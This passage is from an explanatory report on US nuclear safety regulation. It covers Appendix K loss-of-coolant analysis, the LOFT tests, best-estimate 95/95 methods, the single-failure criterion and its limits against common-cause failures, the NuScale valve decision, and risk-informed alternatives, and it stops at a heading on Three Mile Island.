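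In December 1973, the Commission lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and wrote the pessimistic assumptions into the regulations as Appendix K. It did not make licensing wait for a full test. The critics had shown that the evidence was thin, and the Commission used fixed margins to make up for that, though whether the margins were large enough was still a matter of judgment.

### Pessimism required by rule

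At first, every applicant had to use Appendix K. NRC staff count about 40 required or acceptable features in it, most of them about the physics of the accident. The rule for decay heat is probably the most important. The analyst calculates decay heat from a 1971 draft industry standard, assuming that the core has been running forever, and then adds 20%. In the U.S. EPR, that 20% would add about 20 MW of heat when the temperature peaks in a large-break accident.

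eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* also requires the analysis to assume that the reactor starts at no less than 1.02 times its licensed power, to allow for measurement errors. NEI's *Comments on Proposed Rulemaking on Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* quotes a question in which the NRC noted that the record of the original rulemaking did not appear to explain the choice of 2%.

NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) lets plant owners reduce this margin if they can show that their instruments are accurate enough. AREVA planned to measure feedwater flow with ultrasound and so allowed only 0.48%, or 22 MW instead of 92 MW. For the AP1000's large break, Westinghouse allowed 1%, and NRC reviewers noted that it had not described the instruments it would use.

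The analyst also makes assumptions about equipment. Emergency cooling has to work both with and without power from the grid. Losing grid power stops the main coolant pumps and delays the emergency pumps while the diesel generators start. The analyst then also assumes the single failure that would do the most damage.

With few exceptions, the analyst may rely only on safety-related equipment. For example, AREVA assumes in its small-break analysis that the plant's ordinary system for topping up the coolant does not work, because it is not safety-related. NRC's *Transient and Accident Analyses* gives three exceptions for the AP1000. Westinghouse may assume that other equipment works if this makes the accident worse, if only a random and detectable failure unrelated to the accident could disable it, or if it serves as a backup.

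The effect of these assumptions is hard to add up, because they do not always push in the same direction. Losing the grid sounds worse than keeping it. But for some of the smaller breaks that AREVA studied, the cladding gets hotter if the coolant pumps keep running, because they continue to push liquid water out of the break. A larger hole is not always worse either. AREVA used Appendix K for its small breaks and calculated these peak temperatures with the grid lost:

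| Break diameter | Peak cladding temperature |
|---|---|
| 2.0 inches | No heating |
| 6.0 inches | 1,125°F |
| 6.5 inches | 1,638°F |
| 7.0 inches | 1,587°F |
| 9.7 inches | 1,435°F |

In these calculations, a half-inch difference in break diameter changed the peak temperature by 513°F. An analyst who tried only the smallest and largest breaks would have underestimated the highest temperature by about 200°F. This is why section 50.46 requires calculations for breaks of different sizes and locations.

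### Breaking a real reactor

The test the critics had asked for took place in December 1978 at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho, a small working reactor of about 50 MW built for the purpose. Operators opened valves to simulate a severed cold leg. The hottest cladding reached only about 960°F, and water rewetted the rods within seconds, during blowdown. The codes had not predicted this rewetting, and Appendix K did not allow applicants to count on it.

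The result depended partly on the coolant pumps, which kept pushing water through the core. When operators made the pumps slow down quickly in a 1982 test, there was no widespread early rewetting, and the cladding reached about 1,480°F, still more than 700°F below the limit.

Researchers also used the tests to check their computer codes. Coddington and Gill ran four calculations of a LOFT experiment in which a cold leg broke completely at 47 MW and the pumps coasted down. They compared two versions of a code called TRAC. In one calculation they narrowed the gap between the fuel and its cladding, which reduced the heat stored in the fuel when the accident began. To predict the early peak, an analyst must get the width of this gap right, among other things.

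LOFT was good evidence that emergency cooling could work and that Appendix K was pessimistic for accidents of this kind. It was weaker evidence about the exact temperatures in a large plant, because its fuel was less than half the usual height and the sensors on the outside of the rods may have helped cool them. In the 1980s, German engineers studied the bypass problem in a full-size model of a reactor vessel and found that more water reached the bottom than the small tests had suggested. The critics had been right that the models lacked proof, but the experiments mostly supported the Commission's view that emergency cooling would work.

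### Why 59 runs are enough

With better data available, the NRC amended section 50.46 in September 1988. Applicants could now use a best-estimate model, meant to predict what would really happen, if they accounted for its uncertainty and showed with a "high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the limits. They could also still use Appendix K, though the Commission had asked the public in the Federal Register whether to phase it out. A plant that calculates a lower temperature can use the extra room under the limit to produce more power. The Commission had also asked whether to forbid such power increases until other safety questions were settled, since the change could allow a core to hold 5 to 10% more fission products.

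An analyst using the best-estimate method first gives each uncertain quantity a range. AREVA's list includes the size of the break, the decay heat, the pressure in the accumulators and the rate at which steam removes heat from the rods. For each run, the computer picks a random value for each quantity and simulates the whole accident.

With 59 random runs, the hottest is an upper bound for at least 95% of possible runs, with 95% confidence. Engineers call this a 95/95 bound. Let T be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. A single random run has a 95% chance of staying below T, so the chance that n independent runs all do so is 0.95^n. This is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.85% for 59, so 59 is the smallest number that gives more than 95% confidence that at least one run, and therefore the hottest, reaches T.

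The calculation does not depend on the shape of the distribution or on how many quantities vary, but it covers only one result at a time. Bounding the peak temperature, local oxidation and total oxidation together takes 124 runs, the number Westinghouse used for the AP1000.

Half of AREVA's runs for the first fuel load peaked below about 1,244°F, and the hottest was still 505°F under the limit, so a 95/95 bound does not mean that the plant has a 5% chance of failing. The method also keeps many of the older pessimistic assumptions. AREVA fixed unfavorable values for whether the grid failed, whether a second train was available and whether the control rods dropped, rather than letting the computer vary them.

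Random sampling cannot correct a wrong range or add a physical process that the code leaves out. NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005) therefore calls for experiments on individual processes to check each part of a model, and experiments on whole systems to check how the parts interact. The applicant must test the same frozen version of the code that it submits, because even a small change can have unintended effects. It must also compare the predictions with every important measurement, since two errors can cancel and make one result look right. Records from real plants can serve as supporting evidence, but plant instruments usually don't record enough detail to test a specific model.

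The best-estimate approach has since spread. Westinghouse (2024) describes a single method that covers breaks of every size, and dozens of operating reactors have adopted it.

Even an accurate temperature is useful only if the limit it is compared with is correct. Later research found that cladding can become brittle in ways the 1973 criteria did not account for. For example, hydrogen absorbed over years of normal operation can make the metal brittle before oxidation reaches 17%. In March 2014 the NRC proposed new limits in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*.

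## What does the single-failure criterion require?

The single-failure criterion requires the designer to build systems that still do their job after any single failure, as the regulations define it. The rules require the analysis to assume a failure but don't name the component that fails. When AREVA analyzes a large pipe break in the U.S. EPR, for example, it assumes that one train of emergency pumps fails.

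### One occurrence, one failure

The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Part 50, Appendix A) defines a single failure as an occurrence that causes the "loss of capability of a component to perform its intended safety functions". A component can lose this capability without breaking, as when an undamaged pump has no electricity.

Several failures that result from one occurrence count as one. If a diesel generator fails to start, and the pump, valves and fans that depend on it cannot run, that is a single failure. This makes the rule stricter than its name suggests, because the designer must account for everything that each failure disables. Appendix A lists systematic failures of redundant parts in the protection and reactivity control systems among the matters it leaves unsettled, so a plant can meet the definition and still be vulnerable to common-cause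 failure. This is so even though the definition, read literally, might cover a design mistake that disables both trains at once.

The definition also distinguishes active components from passive ones. Roughly, active components, such as pumps and motor-driven valves, have to move or change state to do their job, while passive components, such as pipes and tanks, do not. A system meets the criterion if it keeps working after any one active component fails, assuming all the passive ones work, and also after any one passive component fails, assuming all the active ones work.

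In electrical systems, the designer should always consider passive failures, such as a short circuit in a cable. For fluid systems, which carry water or gas, the conditions for considering a passive failure are "under development", according to a footnote. The Atomic Energy Commission published the criteria in February 1971, and the footnote was still in place in August 2026.

### Which systems must pass?

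The requirement comes from the numbered criteria that refer to the definition of a single failure, not from the definition itself. Seven of these criteria require a system to work despite a single failure, and Criteria 24 and 25 apply similar reasoning to control equipment.

| Criterion | System | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | On-site electric power, including batteries | Power the safety equipment |
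| 21 | Protection system | Detect trouble, shut the reactor down and start the safety equipment |
| 24 | Protection system and ordinary controls | Stay separate enough that a failed control component leaves the protection system with its full redundancy |
| 25 | Protection system | Keep the fuel within its limits after one malfunction of the reactivity controls, such as an accidental withdrawal of control rods |
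| 34 | Residual heat removal | Carry decay heat away from the core |
| 35 | Emergency core cooling | Cool the core after any loss of coolant |
| 38 | Containment heat removal | Bring down the pressure and temperature in the containment after a LOCA |
| 41 | Containment atmosphere cleanup | Control fission products, hydrogen and other gases in the containment |
| 44 | Cooling water | Carry heat from safety equipment to a final heat sink, such as a river or the sea |

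Criteria 34, 35, 38, 41 and 44 share almost the same wording. Each requires a system to work with only on-site power and with only grid power, even if there is a single failure in either case. Losing the grid therefore does not count as the single failure.

Criterion 17 is less strict about the grid connection. It requires two physically independent circuits from the grid but allows them to share a switchyard, so one accident there could cut both.

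Appendix A does not specify how many trains any of these systems needs. It lists the minimum redundancy of fluid systems as another unfinished matter. In practice, the analysis determines how many are needed.

### Working through a two-train system

IEEE 379, a standard from the engineering society IEEE (2014), sets out the single-failure analysis for electrical power, instruments and controls. The NRC endorses the 2000 edition in Regulatory Guide 1.53. A separate standard, *Single failure criteria for light water reactor safety-related fluid systems*, covers both active and passive failures in pumps, pipes and valves.

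Electropedia's *single failure criterion*, an entry in an international dictionary of electrical terms, lists what the analyst has to combine. In order, the steps are:

1. Start with the design-basis event. Add every failure and every unwanted action of a system that causes the event or results from it.
2. Add every failure that engineers can identify but that no test or alarm would reveal, since such a fault could have been present for years.
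3. Fail one more component, along with everything that depends on it, and check whether the safety function survives. Then restore that component and repeat the step with the next one.

The extra failure may happen before the event or at any time during it, so a pump that starts normally and stops an hour later also counts.

Suppose a plant has two identical cooling trains, A and B, and either can cool the core alone. Each has a diesel generator, a pump and an injection valve that must open. Both pumps draw water from one tank through a shared suction valve, which must also open. A pipe breaks and the grid fails at the same moment.

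| Component that fails | What fails with it | What remains | Does the system pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator A | Pump A and injection valve A, which have no power | Train B | Yes |
| Pump A | Nothing else | Train B | Yes |
| Injection valve A | The flow from pump A | Train B | Yes |
| Any of the same parts in train B | The rest of train B, or its flow | Train A | Yes |
| Shared suction valve | The flow from both pumps | Nothing | No |

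The designer could add a second suction valve in parallel. The two valves would need power from different diesels. If they shared one, its failure would leave both valves shut and the surviving pump without water.

The first two steps can change the result. If the jet from the broken pipe would cut the power cable to pump B, the event disables train B, and the failure of diesel generator A then leaves no train working. The result is the same if a contact in train B's starting circuit could stick without any test revealing it. The designer would have to move the cable in the first case and improve the test in the second.

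With the suction valve fixed, the system meets the single-failure criterion. Its two diesels, two pumps and two injection valves can fail in 15 pairs, nine of which would disable both trains. The criterion requires the designer to consider a pair only if one occurrence causes both failures.

The single-failure criterion covers human errors as well as equipment failures. When an applicant describes its emergency cooling, the NRC expects the failure analysis to include any operator error that moves an electrically operated valve to a harmful position.

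A related standard, IEEE 603, covers ordinary equipment that can both cause an event and weaken the protection against it. Suppose three sensors measure the water level in a steam generator, and the protection system shuts the reactor down when two of them read low. The ordinary control system uses one of the same sensors to regulate the water supply. If that sensor wrongly reads high, the control system cuts the supply, and the sensor will not register the low level that follows. IEEE 603 requires the other two sensors to cope with a separate single failure, but if one of them fails, the only one left cannot trigger a shutdown by itself. With a fourth sensor, two would still be working after both failures, which is enough to shut the reactor down.

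### Why does the U.S. EPR have four trains?

A two-train system meets the single-failure criterion only while both trains are available. If pump B is out for maintenance when the pipe breaks, the failure of diesel generator A leaves neither train working.

Criterion 21 requires that taking a channel of the protection system out of service not reduce the system below its minimum redundancy, unless the designer can otherwise show that the system is reliable enough. The criteria for cooling systems have no such clause. Plants with two trains instead rely on their technical specifications, which limit how long a train may be out of service, often to 72 hours for emergency cooling. The plant could not survive every single failure during that time, and the operator accepts this because the period is short.

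In AREVA's pipe-break analysis, maintenance, the assumed failure and the broken leg account for three of the U.S. EPR's four trains, and the fourth cools the core. In a large pipe break, the number of trains a designer needs is therefore roughly

trains needed to cool the core + trains in maintenance + trains that fail + trains that feed the break.

For the U.S. EPR, this sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 trains. The single-failure criterion accounts for only one of the three spare trains. The maintenance allowance accounts for another, which lets the operator repair a train while the reactor is running.

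### Failures that an applicant may ignore

NRC staff have never applied the phrase "any active component" in Appendix A as absolutely as it sounds. In June 1977 the commissioners heard a briefing on how likely plants were to lose direct-current power. Chilk (1977), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded that they also asked about the progress of a paper on the single-failure criterion. The staff finished the paper, SECY-77-439, that August.

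*Application of the Single Failure Criterion to NuScale Power LLC's Inadvertent Actuation Block Valves* (Doane, 2019), which the NRC's top staff official sent to the commissioners, gives the main points of a 1977 staff paper on the criterion. The 1977 paper described the criterion's purpose as "promoting reliability through the enforced provision of redundancy". The staff required analysis only of components "judged to have a credible chance of failure", not of every conceivable failure. They also left out some failures that would matter only in combination with other unlikely events.

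The 1977 paper also filled much of the gap that Appendix A leaves for fluid systems. It defined an active failure as one in which a component that relies on mechanical movement does not complete its function on demand, or moves when it should not. A passive failure is a breach in the pressure boundary or a mechanical fault that disturbs a flow path. For the first phase of emergency cooling, the staff assumed only the worst active failure. For the long phase that follows, when pumps recirculate water, they assumed either the worst active failure or one passive failure. In the safety analysis of the reactor company NuScale, the long phase begins 24 hours into the event, according to the NRC.

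A simple check valve fits these definitions badly. It lets water flow in only one direction, usually with a flap that the water pushes open. The flap relies on mechanical movement, yet the staff classed its failure to open as passive. According to Doane, the staff considered such a failure too unlikely to be credible. In practice, then, "passive" has partly meant "unlikely to fail".

By 1994, designers were proposing plants that cool the core by gravity and natural circulation, which push on a check valve much more weakly than a pump does. Operating experience also suggested that check valves were less reliable than engineers had thought. With the Commission's approval, the staff therefore began treating check valves in these new plants as active components, unless the applicant had test or operating data showing that they were as reliable as passive ones.

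### Versions in other countries

*Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion* (Basic and Vrbanic, 2015), written for Canada's nuclear regulator, compares versions of the rule. It starts with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in the United Nations system whose safety standards many countries use as a model. The IAEA's version has the same basic idea as the US rule but differs in three details.

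The IAEA's rule explicitly counts an unwanted action, such as a valve opening without a command, as a failure. The 1977 staff paper does too, but the definition in Appendix A does not mention unwanted actions.

The IAEA also requires the designer to take the failure of a passive component into account unless the analysis shows, with a high level of confidence, that such a failure is very unlikely and that the initiating event would not affect the component's function. In the United States, by contrast, an applicant can normally leave passive failures out of the early phase of emergency cooling without making that case for each component.

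The last difference is what has to survive the failure. The American criteria apply to systems one at a time. The IAEA applies its rule to a "safety group", all the equipment that responds to a particular initiating event. If two different systems can each do the same job, the group could in principle pass even though neither system has a spare train. Traditional Canadian practice was partly similar. *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to the Advanced CANDU Reactor (ACR)* (Nie, Stretch and colleagues, 2006) explains that designers of Canada's CANDU reactors provided two sets of systems for the essential safety functions and aimed for a probabilistic safety goal.

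Countries also differ on maintenance. Under the IAEA standard, if operators plan to service safety equipment while the reactor runs, the design must allow this without a significant loss of reliability. Finland goes further by requiring some safety functions to keep working if one component fails while another is out of service for repair or maintenance. Meeting the Finnish rule often takes more trains than the American criteria require.

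A stricter rule does not necessarily make a plant safer. Basic and Vrbanic warn that excessively pessimistic assumptions can impose constraints that make components less reliable. In *Deterministic Criteria Versus Probabilistic Analyses* (1980), Weaver similarly argued that strict adherence to the single-failure criterion could lead to a less reliable system than the designer might otherwise have built.

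### The NuScale valve

In 2017 NRC staff began reviewing a small reactor design from NuScale and found that the company had not assumed the failure of an important valve. The resulting dispute reached the commissioners.

NuScale's emergency cooling system works without pumps. Five main valves on the reactor vessel open to connect the vessel to the containment vessel around it. They must not open while the reactor is still at high pressure. Each main valve is held shut by a small trip valve as long as the trip valve has electricity. If the power fails at high pressure, the trip valve opens, and a second small valve, the inadvertent actuation block valve, has to close immediately to keep the main valve shut. When the pressure has fallen far enough, the block valve reopens and releases the main valve.

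NuScale's power supply was not safety-related, so its accident analysis had to assume that the supply failed. Most of the design-basis events therefore depended on the block valves. In the worst of them, one main valve opens by mistake and the other four block valves must close. If one of those four failed, two main valves would be open at high pressure. Doane reports that, in staff calculations, this could push the fuel past its thermal limits and raise the peak pressure in the containment.

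NuScale argued that closing was a passive function, as it was for a check valve, and that the 1977 paper did not require reliability data to prove it. The company also pointed out that the core would not be seriously damaged even if a block valve failed. The staff answered that avoiding serious damage was not enough, because NuScale itself classed the mistaken opening of a main valve as an anticipated operational occurrence, and such events must not damage the fuel at all.

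The staff objected mainly because the valve had no operating history and had undergone only limited testing. It had to close quickly and seal on the first attempt, possibly while hot, borated water flashed to steam around it. NuScale had promised to design and test it to the industry's codes, but the staff did not consider that sufficient. They argued that if meeting the codes were enough to rule out a failure, plants would not need redundant emergency pumps either.

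Doane asked the commissioners to affirm that applicants must assume the worst single active failure unless they can show "with high confidence" that it is not credible. NuScale could then have redone its analysis, changed the design, requested an exemption or tried to show that the block valves would very rarely have to act. The remaining option was to accept NuScale's position outright, which many of the staff involved thought would weaken defense in depth.

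On July 2, 2019, the Commission told the staff to review the accident analysis "without assuming a single active failure of the inadvertent actuation block valve to close". In the passage quoted in the NRC staff's final evaluation the following year, the Commission justified this by its goals for the frequency of core damage and large releases. This justification concerned the risk of the whole plant and did not resolve the staff's doubts about the valve, though a plant can be safe enough overall even if one of its valves is unproven.

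The staff still described the valve as an active component in that evaluation, but they found that the cooling system could do its job "assuming a single failure", because NuScale had analyzed a main valve failing to open. They concluded that the NRC has kept some discretion over when to apply the criterion. An applicant cannot exempt a component on its own, but the Commission can decide that a particular failure need not be assumed, even against the advice of its engineers. NuScale asked for a formal exemption from the electric power provisions of Criterion 35, but it did not need one from the single-failure requirement in the same sentence.

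## How much reliability does the single-failure criterion give?

The Commission cited the risk of the whole plant when it let NuScale leave out the failure of its block valve. The single-failure criterion itself does not measure risk, because an analyst who applies it counts failures without considering how likely each one is.

Suppose one plant has two emergency pumps that each fail to start one time in ten, and another has two that each fail one time in 1,000. Both plants meet the single-failure criterion, but if the pumps fail independently, the first plant loses both on one demand in 100 and the second on one demand in a million. Sorensen explains in NRC's *Some Observations on Risk-Informing Appendices A & B*, written for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in 2002, that the design criteria set no reliability figures for safety systems. They require redundancy and diversity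 (different kinds of equipment for the same job), on the presumption that better reliability will follow.

Probability matters only in excluding vessel rupture from the list of design-basis accidents, as the NRC acknowledged in the Federal Register (2004), and in exempting some components from the assumption that they fail. Once an accident is on the list and a component is a credible candidate for failure, frequent and rare failures count equally.

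### Why a third train barely helps

Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities is correct only if one pump's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. This isn't true of common-cause failures, in which several redundant components fail from one shared cause. *Common Cause Failures*, a 2005 set of course slides on the power supply of data centers, gives examples that would apply equally to a reactor's diesel generators: bad fuel, poor lubrication, a manufacturing flaw, a faulty maintenance procedure, or a flood. The single-failure criterion, which Nie and colleagues say is intended to address random failures, does little about these.

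The simplest way to put a number on the problem is the beta-factor model. Let Q be the probability that a train fails when needed, and let β (beta) be the fraction of those failures whose cause disables every train at once. The probability that all n trains fail together is then approximately

P = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]^n

The first term is the shared cause. The second is the chance that the trains all fail separately. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.05, both chosen for illustration, two trains give

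P = 0.0005 + 0.0095² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059.

This is almost six times the 0.0001 that independent trains would give, and about 85% of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a third identical train reduces the independent-failure term to less than one in a million but does not change the shared-cause term, so the total falls only to 0.0005.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two trains both fail | Three trains all fail | Improvement from the third train |
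|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 100 times |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 2 times |
| 5% | 0.00059 | 0.0005 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 0.0011 | 0.001 | 1.1 times |

A designer with money for one improvement might do better to spend it on something other than a third train. If better maintenance halved each train's failure probability and β stayed at 5%, the probability of two trains failing together would be 0.00027, which is lower than for three of the original trains. Halving β instead, perhaps by buying the second pump from a different manufacturer, would give 0.00035. Neither change would affect whether the plant meets the single-failure criterion.

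The model is crude because it assumes that every shared cause disables all the trains, so it underestimates the benefit of a third train if some causes would disable only two. The value of β is also hard to measure, since common-cause failures are rare and one plant's experience may not apply to another. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* acknowledges significant uncertainties in the agency's assessments and says that some could lead it to overestimate the problem. Still, even at a β of 1%, shared causes remove most of the benefit of a third train.

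### A rare case required, a likelier one left out

The same arithmetic shows how the criterion directs an analyst's attention. For illustration, we can assume that a large pipe in the two-train plant breaks five times in a million years and that the plant loses its grid connection three times in 100 years. The chance that at least one train fails is 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.00059, or about 0.019.

| Sequence | Calculation | Frequency per year | Does the criterion require it? |
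|---|---|---|---|
| Large pipe break, then failure of either train | 0.000005 × 0.019 | About 1 in 10 million | Yes |
| Loss of the grid, then failure of both trains | 0.03 × 0.00059 | About 1.8 in 100,000 | No |

The omitted sequence is about 180 times as frequent as the required one. It is also worse, because it leaves the plant with no working safety train, whereas after the pipe break the other train still cools the core. The required case is rarer than shown in the table, because the analyst must also consider losing the grid during the pipe break.

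Different inputs would change the ratio, but the omitted sequence would probably still be the more frequent one. Without common-cause failures, it would still be 30 times as frequent as the other. At a β of 5%, the two would be equally frequent only if large pipes broke about once every 1,100 years at each plant.

The omitted sequence does not always end in a melted core, because the grid may come back or a steam-driven pump may keep running. But it was serious enough that the NRC later wrote a separate rule for station blackout. The pipe-break calculation is also useful, even though such breaks are rare, because it determines how large the pumps must be.

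The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised the same concern in its *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005), saying that the single-failure requirements sometimes focus attention on very infrequent events that may contribute little to risk. The committee cited NRC staff studies that varied the redundancy of different systems in computer models of real plants and recalculated the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year. Reducing redundancy raised this frequency greatly for some systems and hardly at all for others, a difference of about a factor of 100 that the criterion does not take into account.

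### A candle at Browns Ferry

On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama held a candle to an opening where cables passed through a wall. He was looking for air leaks, which would make the flame flicker. A draft pulled the flame into the foam that sealed the opening, and the fire spread along the cables into the reactor building.

The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. The operators of Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems, although many of the pumps were undamaged. They kept the core covered by lowering the reactor pressure and using pumps that were not part of emergency cooling, and no fuel melted.

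An extra emergency pump would not have helped if its cables had run through the same space. Under a literal reading of Appendix A, all the effects of the fire could count as one failure. But an analyst who disables one component at a time on a wiring diagram is unlikely to find that failure, because the diagram doesn't show which cables lie side by side. Basic and Vrbanic name fire, flood and human intervention as common causes that could defeat a system designed against a single failure. The NRC later adopted detailed fire-protection rules instead of relying on the criterion to cover fires.

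People can also be the shared cause of multiple failures. In June 1985, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost both its main and its auxiliary feedwater, partly because an operator pressed the wrong buttons and shut off the auxiliary supply to both steam generators. The incident suggested deficiencies in the rules for design-basis accidents and single failures, and the NRC later added these to its generic safety issues, a list of problems that may affect many plants.

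### The same software in every train

Physical separation, which plant owners can use for cables, does not protect copies of a program from the mistakes they share. NRC's *Identification and Analysis of Failure Modes in Digital Instrumentation and Controls* explains that software does not wear out as a pump does. A fault is in the logic from the start, and the system fails when some combination of inputs and internal conditions triggers it. If every train runs the same program and receives similar sensor readings, all of them may reach that combination together. For faults of this kind, β is close to 1 and extra trains add almost no reliability.

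Engineers also lack a reliable list of the ways in which digital systems fail. NRC staff consulted outside experts, reviewed more than 150 documents, compared 11 sets of failure modes and merged them into one. They found that the merged set might not be suitable for judging a system's safety, because a particular system might fail in ways that nobody had identified. Data from operating plants were no substitute, as the staff described them as "statistically insignificant, spotty, and scattered".

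The Commission had set its policy on the problem in 1993, in a decision known as SRM-SECY-93-087. NRC's *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes its four parts:

1. The applicant assesses whether the plant has enough diversity and defense in depth to cope with a common-cause failure of its digital systems.
2. It analyzes each such failure together with each event in the accident analysis. It may use best-estimate methods for this.
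3. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have another means of performing that function or a different one that gives adequate protection. The same fault must be unlikely to disable both. The backup need not be safety-related.
4. The control room must have separate displays and manual controls for the critical safety functions, such as shutting down the reactor and cooling the core.

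If a software fault stops the protection system from starting the emergency pumps after a pipe break, a simple circuit with no software could start them instead, or an operator could use a hard-wired switch if there is enough time. This policy covers some of what the single-failure criterion misses, because the analyst assumes all the trains fail at once and looks for something different that still works.

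The analysis of digital design defects is less strict in other ways. *CCF Criteria Summary*, an undated table on the NRC's website, places a single malfunction within the design basis but a digital design defect beyond it, provided that the developer followed a robust design process. For the defect, the analyst can use realistic assumptions and doesn't have to assume that an accident and a loss of grid power happen together. The backup equipment must be highly reliable or in continuous use, but it doesn't need a duplicate.

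The table also gives two ways to rule out a defect that would stop the main protection systems from acting. The designer can make every shared aspect of the digital design diverse, or test the system in all of its external and internal states. Testing every state is realistic only for very simple devices. A device with 64 bits of memory can have 2^64 internal states, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 585,000 years.

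A strict policy against one kind of failure can keep less reliable equipment in service. According to Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, the difficulty of dealing with digital common-cause failure has led some owners to postpone replacing old analog controls, even as spare parts and suppliers for them disappear. The NRC's own staff say that digital technology increases reliability and brings safety benefits.

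In August 2022 the staff asked the Commission to expand the policy. An applicant might then need no diverse automatic backup, even for the most important safety equipment, if it could show that a particular software failure adds little risk or that measures other than diversity deal with it adequately. The staff tied applicants' requests to existing guidance, including NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), which allows only small increases in risk and requires a plant to keep enough defense in depth and safety margin.

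The staff allowed an applicant to assume a deliberately high probability of software failure and show that the resulting increase in core damage frequency was acceptable, but not to claim that careful programming had made the failure of important equipment improbable, because nobody had enough experience to estimate that probability reliably. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) has since described a method for estimating such probabilities by tracing software faults through a system, but the method does not supply the missing operating experience.

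The staff also kept the requirement for independent manual controls. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted applicants to be allowed to use risk arguments for this requirement too, but the staff replied that without independent controls, a software failure would leave operators unable to perform critical safety functions by hand. An owner could still request an exemption. The Commission approved the expanded policy, with edits, in May 2023.

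### The case for a crude rule

Despite these gaps, the single-failure criterion generally forces the designer to take the most valuable step, adding a second train, even where a sponsor might be tempted to argue that one very good pump is enough. In the illustrative plant, a single train fails on one demand in 100. A second train reduces the probability of failure per demand to 0.00059, an improvement of about 17 times, while a third improves it by only another 1.2 times.

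The criterion also works without failure data, which were scarce when the Atomic Energy Commission issued its design criteria in 1971 and still are for new kinds of equipment. An analyst does not need to know why or how often a diesel generator might fail. A reviewer can repeat the analysis from the plant's drawings and reach a yes or no answer without deciding whether an optimistic failure rate is justified.

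The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards credited the search for the worst single failure with producing a systematic study of each design's weaknesses and generally robust plants. A spare train can also help in events that nobody put on the list. If an unforeseen leak disables one pump, the other is still available unless the leak disables it too. Calculations of the listed accidents don't show how much this helps.

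These advantages are strongest when data are poor and a system has no redundancy. They are weaker for a mature plant with several trains, where most of the remaining risk comes from failures with a shared cause. The owner of such a plant may spend money on redundancy that has little effect. By the early 2000s, the NRC had decades of operating records and was asking whether it could do better.

### Three alternatives and a deferral

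In March 2003 the Commission directed its staff to study alternatives to the criterion for emergency core cooling. The staff broadened the study to all of a plant's safety functions and presented their results in NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion* (SECY-05-0138, 2005). They described three approaches besides continuing to change the rules one issue at a time. All three rely on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which models accident sequences, including those with several failures, and estimates their frequency and consequences.

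The first would use frequencies to decide which failures an accident analysis has to include. It would exclude sufficiently rare sequences and could include more likely ones even if they involved several failures. The owner would have to show that all the excluded sequences together were still rare, since many small risks can add up to a large one. In the illustrative plant, the analysis might drop the pipe break with one failed train and add the loss of the grid with both trains failed.

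The second option would keep the criterion for the equipment that matters most to risk and relax it elsewhere. The NRC already had a process for identifying safety-related equipment of low safety significance, and its staff considered requiring less redundancy for that equipment. This would save money on redundant trains that add little to safety, but would not by itself add protection against common-cause failures.

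The third would replace the demand for a spare component with a reliability target for each safety function. More frequent events would require more redundancy and diversity. Suppose, again for illustration, that core damage from each type of event must stay below one in a million per year. After a loss of the grid, the probability that cooling fails can be at most 0.000001 / 0.03, or about 0.00003. Three identical trains would miss this target by a factor of 15 because a common cause can disable all of them, so the designer would have to add equipment of a different design. After a large pipe break, the same formula allows a failure probability of 0.2, which a single train would easily meet.

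The second result depends on the estimate of how often large pipes break. If they really broke 100 times as often, the allowed probability would fall to 0.002 and the single train would no longer be enough. The single-failure criterion would have required a second train from the start, without anyone having to estimate that frequency.

Enforcement would also be harder. The Advisory Committee pointed out that someone would have to define what counts as failing to meet a reliability target. An inspector can see whether a spare pump exists. But if a pump has a target of one failure in 100 starts and operators test it monthly, it should fail about once every eight years. A pump with twice that failure rate would fail about once every four years, and it could take decades of tests to tell the two apart.

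The staff did not recommend any of the three, and the committee agreed that a choice would be premature. The committee wanted the NRC to ask owners and others whether the benefits would justify the work. According to Doane, the Commission approved publishing the technical report for comment and making any further work part of a wider revision of the reactor rules. NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2005* dates the decision to September 21.

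The NRC put the options out for public comment in May 2006, in *Approaches to Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2006). Four of the document's questions were about the options, including whether to change the criterion in Part 50 separately or as part of a new, optional set of rules. The following year the staff advised against new rulemaking of this kind until someone identified a specific rule that needed it, and the Commission agreed to defer the work. The criterion therefore remained in place for light-water reactors.

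An approach like the third alternative did return for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. In 2019 Doane described an industry method for these reactors as an extension of that alternative. The method uses PRA to examine combinations of failures over a wide range of frequencies, so it does not need to assume a single failure in design-basis accidents. Newer rules have since given reliability targets a larger role.

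## What accidents fell outside the list, and how did regulators respond?

After 1979, US regulators added requirements to address four gaps in the list of design-basis accidents, which had different causes. The leak at Three Mile Island was on the list, but analysts had left out what the operators did. Engineers had not analyzed a reactor's failure to shut down because they judged it too unlikely. Station blackout was left out because it takes more simultaneous failures than the single-failure criterion covers. At Fukushima, the plant's owner had planned for a tsunami but assumed too low a height.

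### The leak at Three Mile Island

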